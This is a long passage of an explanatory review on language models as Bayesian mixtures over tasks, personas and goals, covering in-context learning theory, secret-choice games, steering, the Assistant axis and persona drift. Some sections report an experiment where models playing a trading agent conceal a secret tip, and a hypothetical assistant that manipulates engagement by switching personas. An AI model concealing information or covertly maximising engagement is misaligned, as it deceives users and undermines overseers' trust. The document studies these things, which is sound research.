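In the formula, the share s also depends only on training, so a prompt can change the probabilities of tasks within each predictor but not the balance between the two. A full Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would update that balance too. For example, a long run of points with a slope near 0.4 would soon rule out a prior that allowed only slopes of +1 and −1.

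### Losing the general solution

The trade-off implies that a network can learn the general solution and then lose it. Panwar and colleagues had observed this earlier, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked it in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on the same kind of regression problem, with half the noise variance. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised in its training tasks. Networks with very few tasks approached dMMSE directly, while those with 362 or more approached ridge regression and stayed close to it until training ended.

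Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics about how the posterior over a network's weights changes as data accumulate. After n training examples, the log odds of a simple solution u against a complex solution v are approximately

n(ℓ_v − ℓ_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. If v has the lower loss but the higher coefficient, the first term is negative and its size grows in proportion to n. The second term favours u but grows only with log n, so the first term eventually outweighs it. For instance, if v's loss is lower by 0.001 and its coefficient is higher by 10, this happens after about 117,000 examples. With a tenth of that difference in loss, it takes about 1.4 million.

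The researchers estimated the coefficient by measuring how much the loss rose on average when they perturbed the weights slightly. The estimates for networks that ended up like dMMSE increased with the number of tasks. They passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where networks began to learn the general solution and then lose it, as the explanation predicts. But the estimates unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks approximated dMMSE incompletely. The theory also has a gap, because the formula describes Bayesian inference over weights, while these networks learned by gradient descent.

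Raventós and colleagues saw networks above the threshold keep moving towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that these networks are also approaching the memorizing predictor, and doing so faster, so a long enough run should end in memorization. The time this takes grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and might become effectively infinite once the two predictors are nearly identical. Carroll and colleagues note that their theory also predicts an eventual return to dMMSE, but their runs did not show one. They list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change as possible reasons.

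In practice, a network's prior depends on its width as well as the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, which they model as a smaller penalty for complexity.

### Tasks outside the training mixture

New regression tasks still come from the same Gaussian as the old ones, so they are a mild test of generalization. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of different kinds of function. One mixture combined linear functions that used all 20 inputs with linear functions that used only two. After 16 examples, the network did about as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone, so having to choose between the two kinds barely hurt its performance. For functions that used about four inputs, its predictions fell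 between those of the two specialized networks.

Another network learned straight lines and sine waves. It predicted either well, but its predictions for a sum of the two were erratic unless one contributed so little that the other alone was a good approximation. Yadlowsky and colleagues saw similar failures on waves with frequencies that almost never occurred in training.

The examples had no noise, so a few points from a sum can rule out every line and every individual wave. All hypotheses then give the context a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule defines no posterior. Training did not determine the answers either, because such contexts almost never occurred in it.

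A small change in the training data can affect this considerably. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one network on five separate kinds of wave, and another on four of these and the sum of two of them. After more than 30 examples, the squared error on the sum of all four waves was 0.18 for the first network and 0.0007 for the second, although neither had trained on that sum. Training on one kind of sum was enough for the network to handle most others. A network that started from LLaMA-3, a language model already trained on text, still needed to train on such a sum.

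The range of training tasks can matter as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on or near the training directions, but above it they did well in every direction. With noisy data, the transition came at about 135 degrees.

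A Bayesian whose prior covered only the training directions could at best choose the closest of them. The transformers did better, so they were not computing that mixture. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce the transformers' behaviour. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, 2025) proved a related result for a simplified one-layer transformer. If the training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces, the network can solve tasks at the angles between those subspaces, even though such tasks had zero probability in training.

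### Tests of large language models

All of these networks learned from artificial data with known priors. For a large language model, researchers can at least check whether its predictions are consistent with any Bayesian average over exchangeable data, where order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which every such average satisfies:

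p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁,…,zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁,…,zₙ)

After n observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one. For example, after 7 heads in 10 flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. If the predictor generates a flip and treats it as data, its estimate rises to 9/13 after heads and falls to 8/13 after tails. The average is still (2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 2/3. A model's own samples contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change its prediction.

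Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of observations, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. Given 50 coin flips, the models mostly passed this test when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model compared except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

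That conclusion applies to exchangeable data. A language model has also learned from documents that change subject or end, and an exact mixture over such documents may fail the test. Falck and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the task at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers without assuming exchangeability.

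The test also can't identify a prior, because exact versions of both the memorizing and generalizing predictors would pass, even though they make different predictions on new tasks.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail exact tests of this kind, and measure how much higher the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models is than that of an exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin flips, the difference was 0.011 bits per prediction for the larger model and 0.020 for the smaller one. For scale, the total log loss from predicting a fair coin is one bit per flip. Before scoring, they adjusted each model's output slightly by spreading 1% of the probability evenly over the possible answers.

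The penalty is small, but after 256 flips most reasonable priors give nearly the same prediction. If 64 of the flips are heads, Laplace's rule gives 0.252 for the next flip and the raw frequency gives 0.250. The prior has more effect in short contexts, where Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies, which give zero probability to anything not yet observed.

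*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about priors. All the language models tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Base models mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias. Showing the models example flips improved their predictions much more than describing the bias did. Three flips were enough for a significant improvement, but even 100 didn't fully correct the predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

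They also found that the models gave more influence to recent flips. Their best description of this multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a number slightly below one before adding each new flip. A predictor that does this satisfies the martingale property, because its average estimate after one more flip equals its current one. But its predictions depend on the order of the flips, so it is not an exact Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data. Passing the martingale test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for that kind of prediction.

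Newer results show that scale alone does not remove these errors. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw up to 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved towards 0% or 100% long before the evidence justified it.

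### Bayesian networks that disagree

Even with perfect updating, an estimate depends on the prior. If the context contains ten copies of the point x = 1, y = 0.4, the earlier estimator that allows only slopes of +1 and −1 gives +1 almost all the probability and estimates a slope of 1.00. Ridge regression estimates 4/10.25 = 0.39. The extra evidence widens the disagreement because the two-slope prior gives no probability to slopes near 0.4. If the ten points were at y = 1, which matches a slope from training, the estimates would be 1.00 and 0.98.

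Two networks can therefore each be a Bayesian mixture, agree closely on familiar tasks and still disagree on a new one, even if they were trained on the same data. Some of the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained resembled ridge regression partway through training and dMMSE at the end, so two copies of such a network saved at those two times would disagree. Comparing the copies would reveal the disagreement, but if one copy had come to put all its probability on +1, its predictions alone would not.

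## Tasks, personas and goals as the parts of the mixture

The hidden variables in these experiments were slopes, coin biases and the rules of artificial sequences. Describing a language model as a mixture over goals requires two further steps, from tasks to personas and from personas to goals. Both steps are plausible, but the theorems about tasks don't establish either of them.

### From tasks to personas

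The derivation of the posterior predictive puts no restriction on the hidden variable, so the variable can be the kind of person who is writing as well as the slope of a line. Xie and colleagues' proof about prompts also assumes that each document has one concept throughout and that the examples in the prompt distinguish that concept from all the others. But a novel has many speakers, a forum user can change mood halfway through a post, and nobody has a list of the personas in a training set.

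Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that when current language models predict the next word, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of other agents mentioned in the text. The claim is that models can predict how an agent's observations, internal states and actions are related. It does not imply that the models are agents themselves.

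In the same year, a writer using the name Janus described language models as simulators, meaning rules that generate text, and called the characters in that text simulacra. Training rewards accurate prediction whether or not a character achieves its goals, so one model can simulate characters with opposite goals.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up these terms and described a dialogue agent in two ways. The simpler one is that the agent plays a character, which an opening description sets up and the conversation then extends or overwrites. The other is that the agent maintains a "superposition" of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far. Shanahan and colleagues consider the second more accurate, because the first suggests an actor who has studied a part in advance.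 They wrote mainly about base models and took no position on whether a network explicitly represents these characters.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the idea to finished AI assistants. Their model consists of two claims:

1. During pretraining, language models learn to be predictive models that can simulate diverse personas. These are based on entities in the training data, such as real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
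2. Post-training refines the language model's representation of one particular persona, the Assistant. People who use an AI assistant are primarily interacting with this persona.

Marks and colleagues conclude that the Assistant's traits largely explain how the AI assistant behaves. This leaves room for exceptions, and they consider it an open question whether some of the system's agency comes from outside the persona.

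Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the mixture as a formula:

p\*(u|c) = ∫ p\*(u|c,z) p\*(z|c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance and z is the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The asterisk marks the true distribution of human utterances. This is again a posterior predictive, with z as the hidden variable.

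Such a formula holds for any choice of z, so the formula alone is not evidence about how networks work. Kang and colleagues therefore tested how well models match human speakers. A model that matched them perfectly would predict human replies about as well as its own. Base models came close, but post-trained versions of the same models predicted their own replies much better than human ones. Base models therefore seem to cover the variety of human speakers better, though the test can't show whether they organise that variety by persona. Kang and colleagues also argue that after post-training, the personality part of z hardly depends on the context.

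### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that, unlike a person who plays fairly, a dialogue agent told to think of an object does not choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the agent names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

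An ordinary transcript cannot show whether a player chose an animal in advance or is a mixture of possible choices. Suppose a fair player is equally likely to think of a dog or a cat, and the other player asks whether it barks. Half the time the fair player says yes and later reveals a dog, and half the time they say no and later reveal a cat. A perfect mixture also says yes with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then leaves only the dog. Both therefore produce the same transcripts equally often. The difference appears only when someone reruns a single game from before the answer, because the fair player gives the same answer every time while the mixture's answer can vary.

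*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options, with instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the context stated a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. They also followed a choice of their own about 99% of the time once it was in the context.

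*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) presents this limit as a theorem about agents whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose two secret words both fit a game of Hangman so far, but only one contains the letter that the player guesses next. The agent's probabilities for its reply are the same whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be right for both. The argument requires the secret to vary between games, because a program that always chose "planet" could answer consistently from the visible conversation alone.

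Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open-weight models by splitting each game into branches after four turns. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fit. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2 to 12% of games when the researchers discarded the models' private reasoning after each turn, and in 82 to 98% when the reasoning stayed in the context. In a similar test in which the models played patients with a hidden illness, the pass rates were 2 to 26% without the reasoning and 16 to 82% with it.

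The same thing happened with a commercial product, Google's Gemini 3, in a short demonstration in November 2025. Its reasoning summary showed it choosing "GALAXY", but on the next turn it told the player that the word had no A, and its reasoning was now about "JUNGLE". Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that an agent could easily remedy this by recording its object in a hidden monologue.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has picked one number and answers truthfully, its probabilities of "yes" should sum to one. For 11 models the sum was below 0.05. One version of GPT-4o came close to one, at 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

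These sums are also evidence against a perfect mixture. A mixture over honest players would say "yes" to each number as often as such players choose it, so its sum would also be one. Most of the models therefore neither committed to a number nor accurately predicted what people who had committed to one would say.

In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object, but naming the object at every step raised the share of consistent games only to 21%, and adding the correct rankings of the objects raised it to 27.5%. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause. A perfect mixture would never contradict itself, because each answer would reduce the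 probability of every conflicting object to zero.

Models can also commit to an answer while they are producing it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined two models that had to choose between two documents supporting different answers. Activations measured as the answer formed identified the chosen document almost perfectly. In one of the models, Qwen, activations measured at the end of the prompt were much less informative.

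Shanahan and colleagues compare the agent's role to the secret object, because the agent never fully commits to either. The tests support this comparison for details that neither the weights nor the context settles. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about short character descriptions, which fit many different people. They recommend adding each new trait to the context, because two runs from the same description may develop conflicting traits. But training can also fix a trait in advance, like the word in the program that always chooses "planet". If training makes a model honest in every conversation, regenerating a reply will not produce a dishonest character, even when honesty isn't mentioned in the context.

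### From personas to goals

Marks and colleagues quote a story, completed by a base model, in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model may need a hypothesis about who is writing it, perhaps a novelist or a business teacher. It also has to portray a persona, David, whose goal of getting the job explains the reference. A different author might write the same David, and David could have the same personality but want Linda to succeed.

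One persona can thus be compatible with several goals. A courteous, careful accountant might want clients to pay the correct tax, or might want above all to keep them as clients. These two goals usually lead to the same advice, but they lead to different advice when the correct figure would make a client leave. Several personas can also share a goal, since a blunt accountant may want clients to pay the correct tax too.

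The probability of a goal g given a context c is therefore an average over personas:

p(g|c) = Σ p(g|persona,c) p(persona|c)

Suppose the context makes the courteous accountant 80% likely and the blunt one 20% likely. If 90% of courteous accountants and 50% of blunt ones put correct tax first, the probability of that goal is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Further courteous remarks could make the persona certain, but that would raise the probability only to 0.9, because the remarks don't distinguish between the goals a courteous accountant might have. As in CoinRun, only a situation where the goals lead to different choices can distinguish them.

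A mixture over goals also produces answers that fit one goal or another, not their average. If the model assigns probability 0.82 to the correct figure and 0.18 to a flattering one, it will state one of the two. That figure then becomes part of the context and affects everything after it, much as Shkolnikov's models kept to their earlier choices. The same model could therefore seem to have different goals in two conversations that began identically.

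Stating a goal in a prompt does not ensure that it guides the persona's choices. In another experiment, Shkolnikov had the same two models play Alpha, a trading agent that had used a secret tip and then had to answer a question about it. Hiding the tip preserved the profits in some versions of the scenario and forfeited them in others. In some runs, the prompt also gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. If this objective guided Alpha's choices, it should have made hiding the tip less likely when doing so forfeited the profits. With a positively worded question, the objective raised Gemma's preference for hiding the tip by 12 percentage points when this preserved the profits, but also by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points.

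The objective may have suggested a ruthless kind of trader, who would hide sources whether or not it paid. The objective may also have mattered somewhat in itself, since the effect was smaller when hiding the tip was costly. But the result is exploratory, because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below Shkolnikov's standard.

A system can also pursue a goal that none of its personas has. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant whose post-training rewards keeping users engaged. It might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, if so, switch to another persona. Each persona might care only about its favourite subject, but the switching would reliably prolong the conversation. The goal would then lie in the selection rule, which is the way the network turns a context into weights on personas or goals.

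### Drives that contexts activate

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in 2022, gives a different account of why goals vary with context. It began as a theory of human values. A "shard" is a learned drive that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations like those where it was rewarded. For example, someone may want a biscuit when they see a plate of them and hardly think of biscuits otherwise. The plate activates the desire but isn't evidence about what kind of person they are.

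The main experimental example is a maze-solving network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization. In training, a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner, and features of the maze such as the distance to the cheese helped predict which. The researchers found 11 channels, map-like grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. Changing these channels let the researchers partly steer the agent towards a place of their choice.

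This network learned from rewards and had no writer to infer, so goals can depend on context without any inference about a character. Where the cheese sits in a new maze is no evidence about which goal the training rewarded, so a Bayesian who was unsure of the goal would not update when the cheese moved. But the behaviour does not rule out every Bayesian account, because an agent maximising the average of two possible rewards might also go to whichever target was closer. Results from a small maze network also don't show how a language model trained on text works.

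Two tests could help distinguish these accounts in a language model. In the first, the context contains several cruel remarks, followed by a note that the writer was quoting someone else. The note should cancel most of the remarks' effect if they were evidence about the writer, but much of the effect should remain if they only activated a drive. In the second, the context repeats an earlier remark exactly. A copy that the model could easily have predicted adds little evidence, but it might activate a drive again.

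A third test uses traits that never appeared together in a rewarded situation. Evidence for a persona should shift all the traits that usually go with it, including those the context does not mention, whereas a drive should mainly affect behaviour that training rewarded in similar situations.

A mixed result would be hard to interpret, because drives could also implement Bayesian inference. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a persona. A network could do this addition with features that each respond to one cue, and its predictions would match those of the mixture. The two accounts conflict only if the cues' effects differ from their value as evidence.

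### Whether personas have mental states

*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of what David's desires or the Assistant's intentions are. Realism holds that a model taking on a persona actually has the persona's mental states. Simulationism holds that the model simulates the persona. Fictionalism holds that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, so a statement about the Assistant's desires is like a statement about Sherlock Holmes's.

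The paper defends fictionalism about the Assistant. It objects that realism cannot explain how training would produce the mental states, and that simulationism raises difficult conceptual questions if taken literally. It argues that fictionalism explains the same evidence without these problems. Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a dialogue agent literally has beliefs or intentions, and say that the underlying simulator has no goals of its own, not even simulated ones.

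A realist could reply that some activities are real even when they belong to a character. If a fictional accountant multiplies two large numbers correctly, something must have done the multiplication. Choosing a plan that suits a character's goal may likewise require actual planning. The disagreement is then about whether doing this planning is enough to have an intention.

The mixture's predictions and the effects of its actions are the same on all three views. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when an agent can send email or use other tools, the difference between playing a character that acts for itself and actually acting for itself begins to look moot. The distinction matters more to researchers who study a model's activations, because a pattern associated with deceit might mean that the model is misleading its user or only that it is writing about a liar.

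## How a prompt shifts weight between personas

If a language model treats personas as hypotheses, each line of a prompt should shift the odds between two personas according to how much better one predicts that line than the other. To test this, researchers have given models more and more examples of a persona's answers and measured how quickly the models' own answers changed.

### Examples and steering as changes in log odds

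*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement is something the model would say. The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers in the context, then measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question. That answer was "no" for half the questions, so a habit of saying "yes" could not explain the results. The main tests covered five personas that post-training makes unlikely and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

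The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations while it runs. They took the average difference between the activations for a persona's answers and for the opposite answers, then multiplied it by a number m that set the strength and direction of the push. A single formula covers both methods:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds of the persona, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else. N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no examples or steering. The parameter a is the amount one unit of steering adds to the log odds, γ scales the evidence from the examples, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The persona's probability is o/(1 + o).

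The formula follows the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, in which evidence adds to the prior. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples there are. If the examples were independent and equally informative, their evidence would grow in proportion to N and α would be zero. In language models the evidence grows more slowly, so the formula raises N to a power below one. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier discounted training steps in the same way.

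The persona becomes more likely than not when log o passes zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, with the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering comes at 6² = 36 examples. A steering term a·m of +2 lowers it to 4² = 16.

| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Log odds, steering term +2 | Probability, steering term +2 |
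|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.98 |

Each steering term shifts the log odds by a constant amount, but its effect on behaviour depends on the context. A term of +2 raises the probability by less than 0.02 with no examples and by 0.38 with 16 or 36. A small change near the crossover can therefore look like a sudden change of character.

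For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with data left out of the fit, and its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

### What the fit leaves open

These correlations are high for a formula with four parameters, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for each model and persona, then tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out. The results therefore show that the formula can fill in missing steering strengths, but not that it can predict how a model will respond to a new persona. The fits also used averages over 100 sets of examples, and an average can rise smoothly even if the model switches abruptly in each context.

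The formula allows only two possibilities, the persona and its absence. This simplification might explain part of the slowdown in evidence, because the second possibility covers many other characters, and those who answer most like the persona take the most examples to rule out. If the persona always gives the matching answer, an example adds log 2, or 0.69, to the evidence for the persona over a character who gives that answer half the time, but only 0.11 over one who gives it 90% of the time. An exact Bayesian considering many personas could therefore also learn less from later examples.

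Steering worked only within a limited range. Beyond it, the models' answers approached an even split despite many examples. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, including Phi-4-mini. Most of the tests used small models, although Llama-3.1-70B gave a correlation of 0.98 and began matching a persona after only a few examples.

The models may have learned a task without taking on a persona. The new question always had the same form as the examples, so a model could learn which answers fit a trait without behaving differently elsewhere. The formula also achieved a correlation of 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the examples permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news. The formula appears to describe how these models learn a rule from examples, whether or not the rule belongs to a character.

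The shape of the curves doesn't settle how the model combines its hypotheses either. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether sequences of coin flips were random. As a repeating pattern grew longer, the model switched sharply from confidence that the sequence was random to confidence that it wasn't. They interpreted this as the model selecting the most probable hypothesis, but averaging over several hypotheses can also produce a sharp change. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern over a fair coin, so about nine flips are enough to raise its probability from 5% to 95%.

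### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

If prompts and steering change the same internal quantity, it should be measurable in the network's activations. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to one character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method for finding one, which is to subtract the average activations for one group of responses from those for a contrasting group.

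Marks and colleagues summarise work by Chen and colleagues in 2025, who found such vectors for traits including sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Adding a vector to the activations caused the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, examples in the context and further training also moved the activations along these vectors. This supports the idea that prompting and steering work through a shared representation, but it does not show that the network updates by Bayes' rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that vectors for the five broad personality dimensions used in psychology can be combined algebraically. A persona may therefore combine traits that can vary separately, which a formula with one persona and one alternative cannot represent.

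Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that distinguishes the default Assistant from other characters in general. They had three models (27 to 70 billion parameters) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. For each role, they averaged the activations over the responses in which the model actually played the part. The Assistant axis runs from the mean of these role averages to the average for the default Assistant. It closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers near the Assistant's end and ghosts and bards near the other.

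The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the Assistant, the models more readily claimed human names and histories, and under a strong push some spoke in a mystical style. Pushing base models towards the Assistant's end made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, so part of the axis comes from pretraining.

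Position on the axis measures how much a model resembles the Assistant, but not which other character it resembles. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across all the roles, the model's position on the first turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the second.

The position is also not a probability. G. (2026) found a closer link to evidence in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. G. gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 22 personas and measured how much better the model predicted each persona's text when it had that persona's prompt than when it was the Assistant. In Bayesian terms, this difference is the evidence that the text provides for the persona over the Assistant. It had a correlation of 0.73 with the distance between the persona and the Assistant in the activations,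 so personas further from the Assistant tend to write text that is stronger evidence against it.

### Drift during long conversations

Evidence should accumulate over a conversation, so a model might gradually move away from its default persona. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

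The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This does not fit simple accumulation. If each message added evidence to a running total, the latest message should predict the change well, and the position should depend on the whole conversation. The latest message reflects what came before, so the result doesn't rule out some influence from earlier messages. A Bayesian would also rely mainly on recent text if the hidden variable could change from turn to turn, as a speaker's mood can.

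In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined much longer contexts from real coding sessions. They copied the context at 12 points in a session of 1,242 user turns and, after each copy, asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say it had no preferences after filler text of the same length but choose Python after the real session. Another language model rated from 0 to 3 how closely the answers kept to the usual assistant style. For 17 of the 23 models tested, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points.

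The shift was often already present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly every model measured, although control exchanges suggested that the reminder's content may not have been essential. If the shift came from evidence accumulated over thousands of steps, it should be harder to reverse. The results look more like the model adapting its style to the kind of text in its context, and Ding and colleagues do not assume that any hidden persona had changed.

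Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, a way to limit drift. Unlike steering, which adds the same amount in every context, capping acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. If the model's position on the axis falls below the normal range, capping pushes it back to a fixed minimum. In two of the models, capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

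### Surprise at in-character text

Another test follows the change one token at a time, using each token's surprise, or log loss. G. prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant, and asked what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. G. then fed each answer back to the model twice, once after the original role prompt and once after a prompt that described only a helpful assistant.

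Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high with the mismatched prompt as with the matching one. The difference shrank gradually and was much smaller by the 80th token. We would expect this if the model began with most of its probability on the Assistant and moved it to the pirate as it read the pirate's words.

Bayes' rule makes a stricter prediction. A mixture gives any text at least the persona's prior probability times the probability the persona assigns to that text. The mixture's total surprisal (negative log probability) on the text can therefore exceed the persona's own by at most −log p(persona). With a prior of 5%, that limit is 3.0 nats, an average of at most 0.15 per token after 20 tokens and 0.04 after 80.

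G. reported running averages, which would shrink even if all the extra surprise came from the first few words. The test covered only one question and three personas. Surprise could also fall because the model copies vocabulary from the preceding text. G. calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative. Checking whether the total extra surprise levels off would test it more directly.

### How a model's own words lock in a persona

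The pirate's words were in the prompt, but in ordinary use a model's own output also becomes part of its context. There is no reason to expect a network trained only to predict text to treat its own words differently from anyone else's, so a random choice of word can become evidence about who is speaking.

In the earlier example, persona A has a probability of 95% and makes a sarcastic remark with probability 0.1, while persona B has a probability of 5% and makes one with probability 0.8. If the model happens to produce one sarcastic remark, that remark raises the probability of B from 5% to 30%, without any contribution from the user. A second raises it to 77%, and a third to 96%.

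However, exact Bayesian updating would not make B more common on average, just as with the coin flips in the martingale test. The first remark is sarcastic with probability 0.135, in which case the probability of B rises to 29.6%. Otherwise it falls to 1.2%. The average is still 0.135 × 0.296 + 0.865 × 0.012 = 0.05. Each conversation settles on one persona, but only about 5% settle on B.

That balance depends on sampling from the model's actual probabilities. Developers often use a lower "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the effect on a base model's entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. When the model sampled from its own probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant as the text grew. At lower temperatures entropy fell steadily, so the model became more certain as its context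 filled with its own unusually predictable text.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model hold 20-turn debates on 20 topics and compared the wording of the replies numerically. Different models sounded similar at first, but each then moved towards its own characteristic style. Repeated runs of the same model reached similar styles, whereas chance alone would have sent them in different directions. Replacing the opposing roles with neutral ones made little difference. When two different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles, but some changed much more than their partners.

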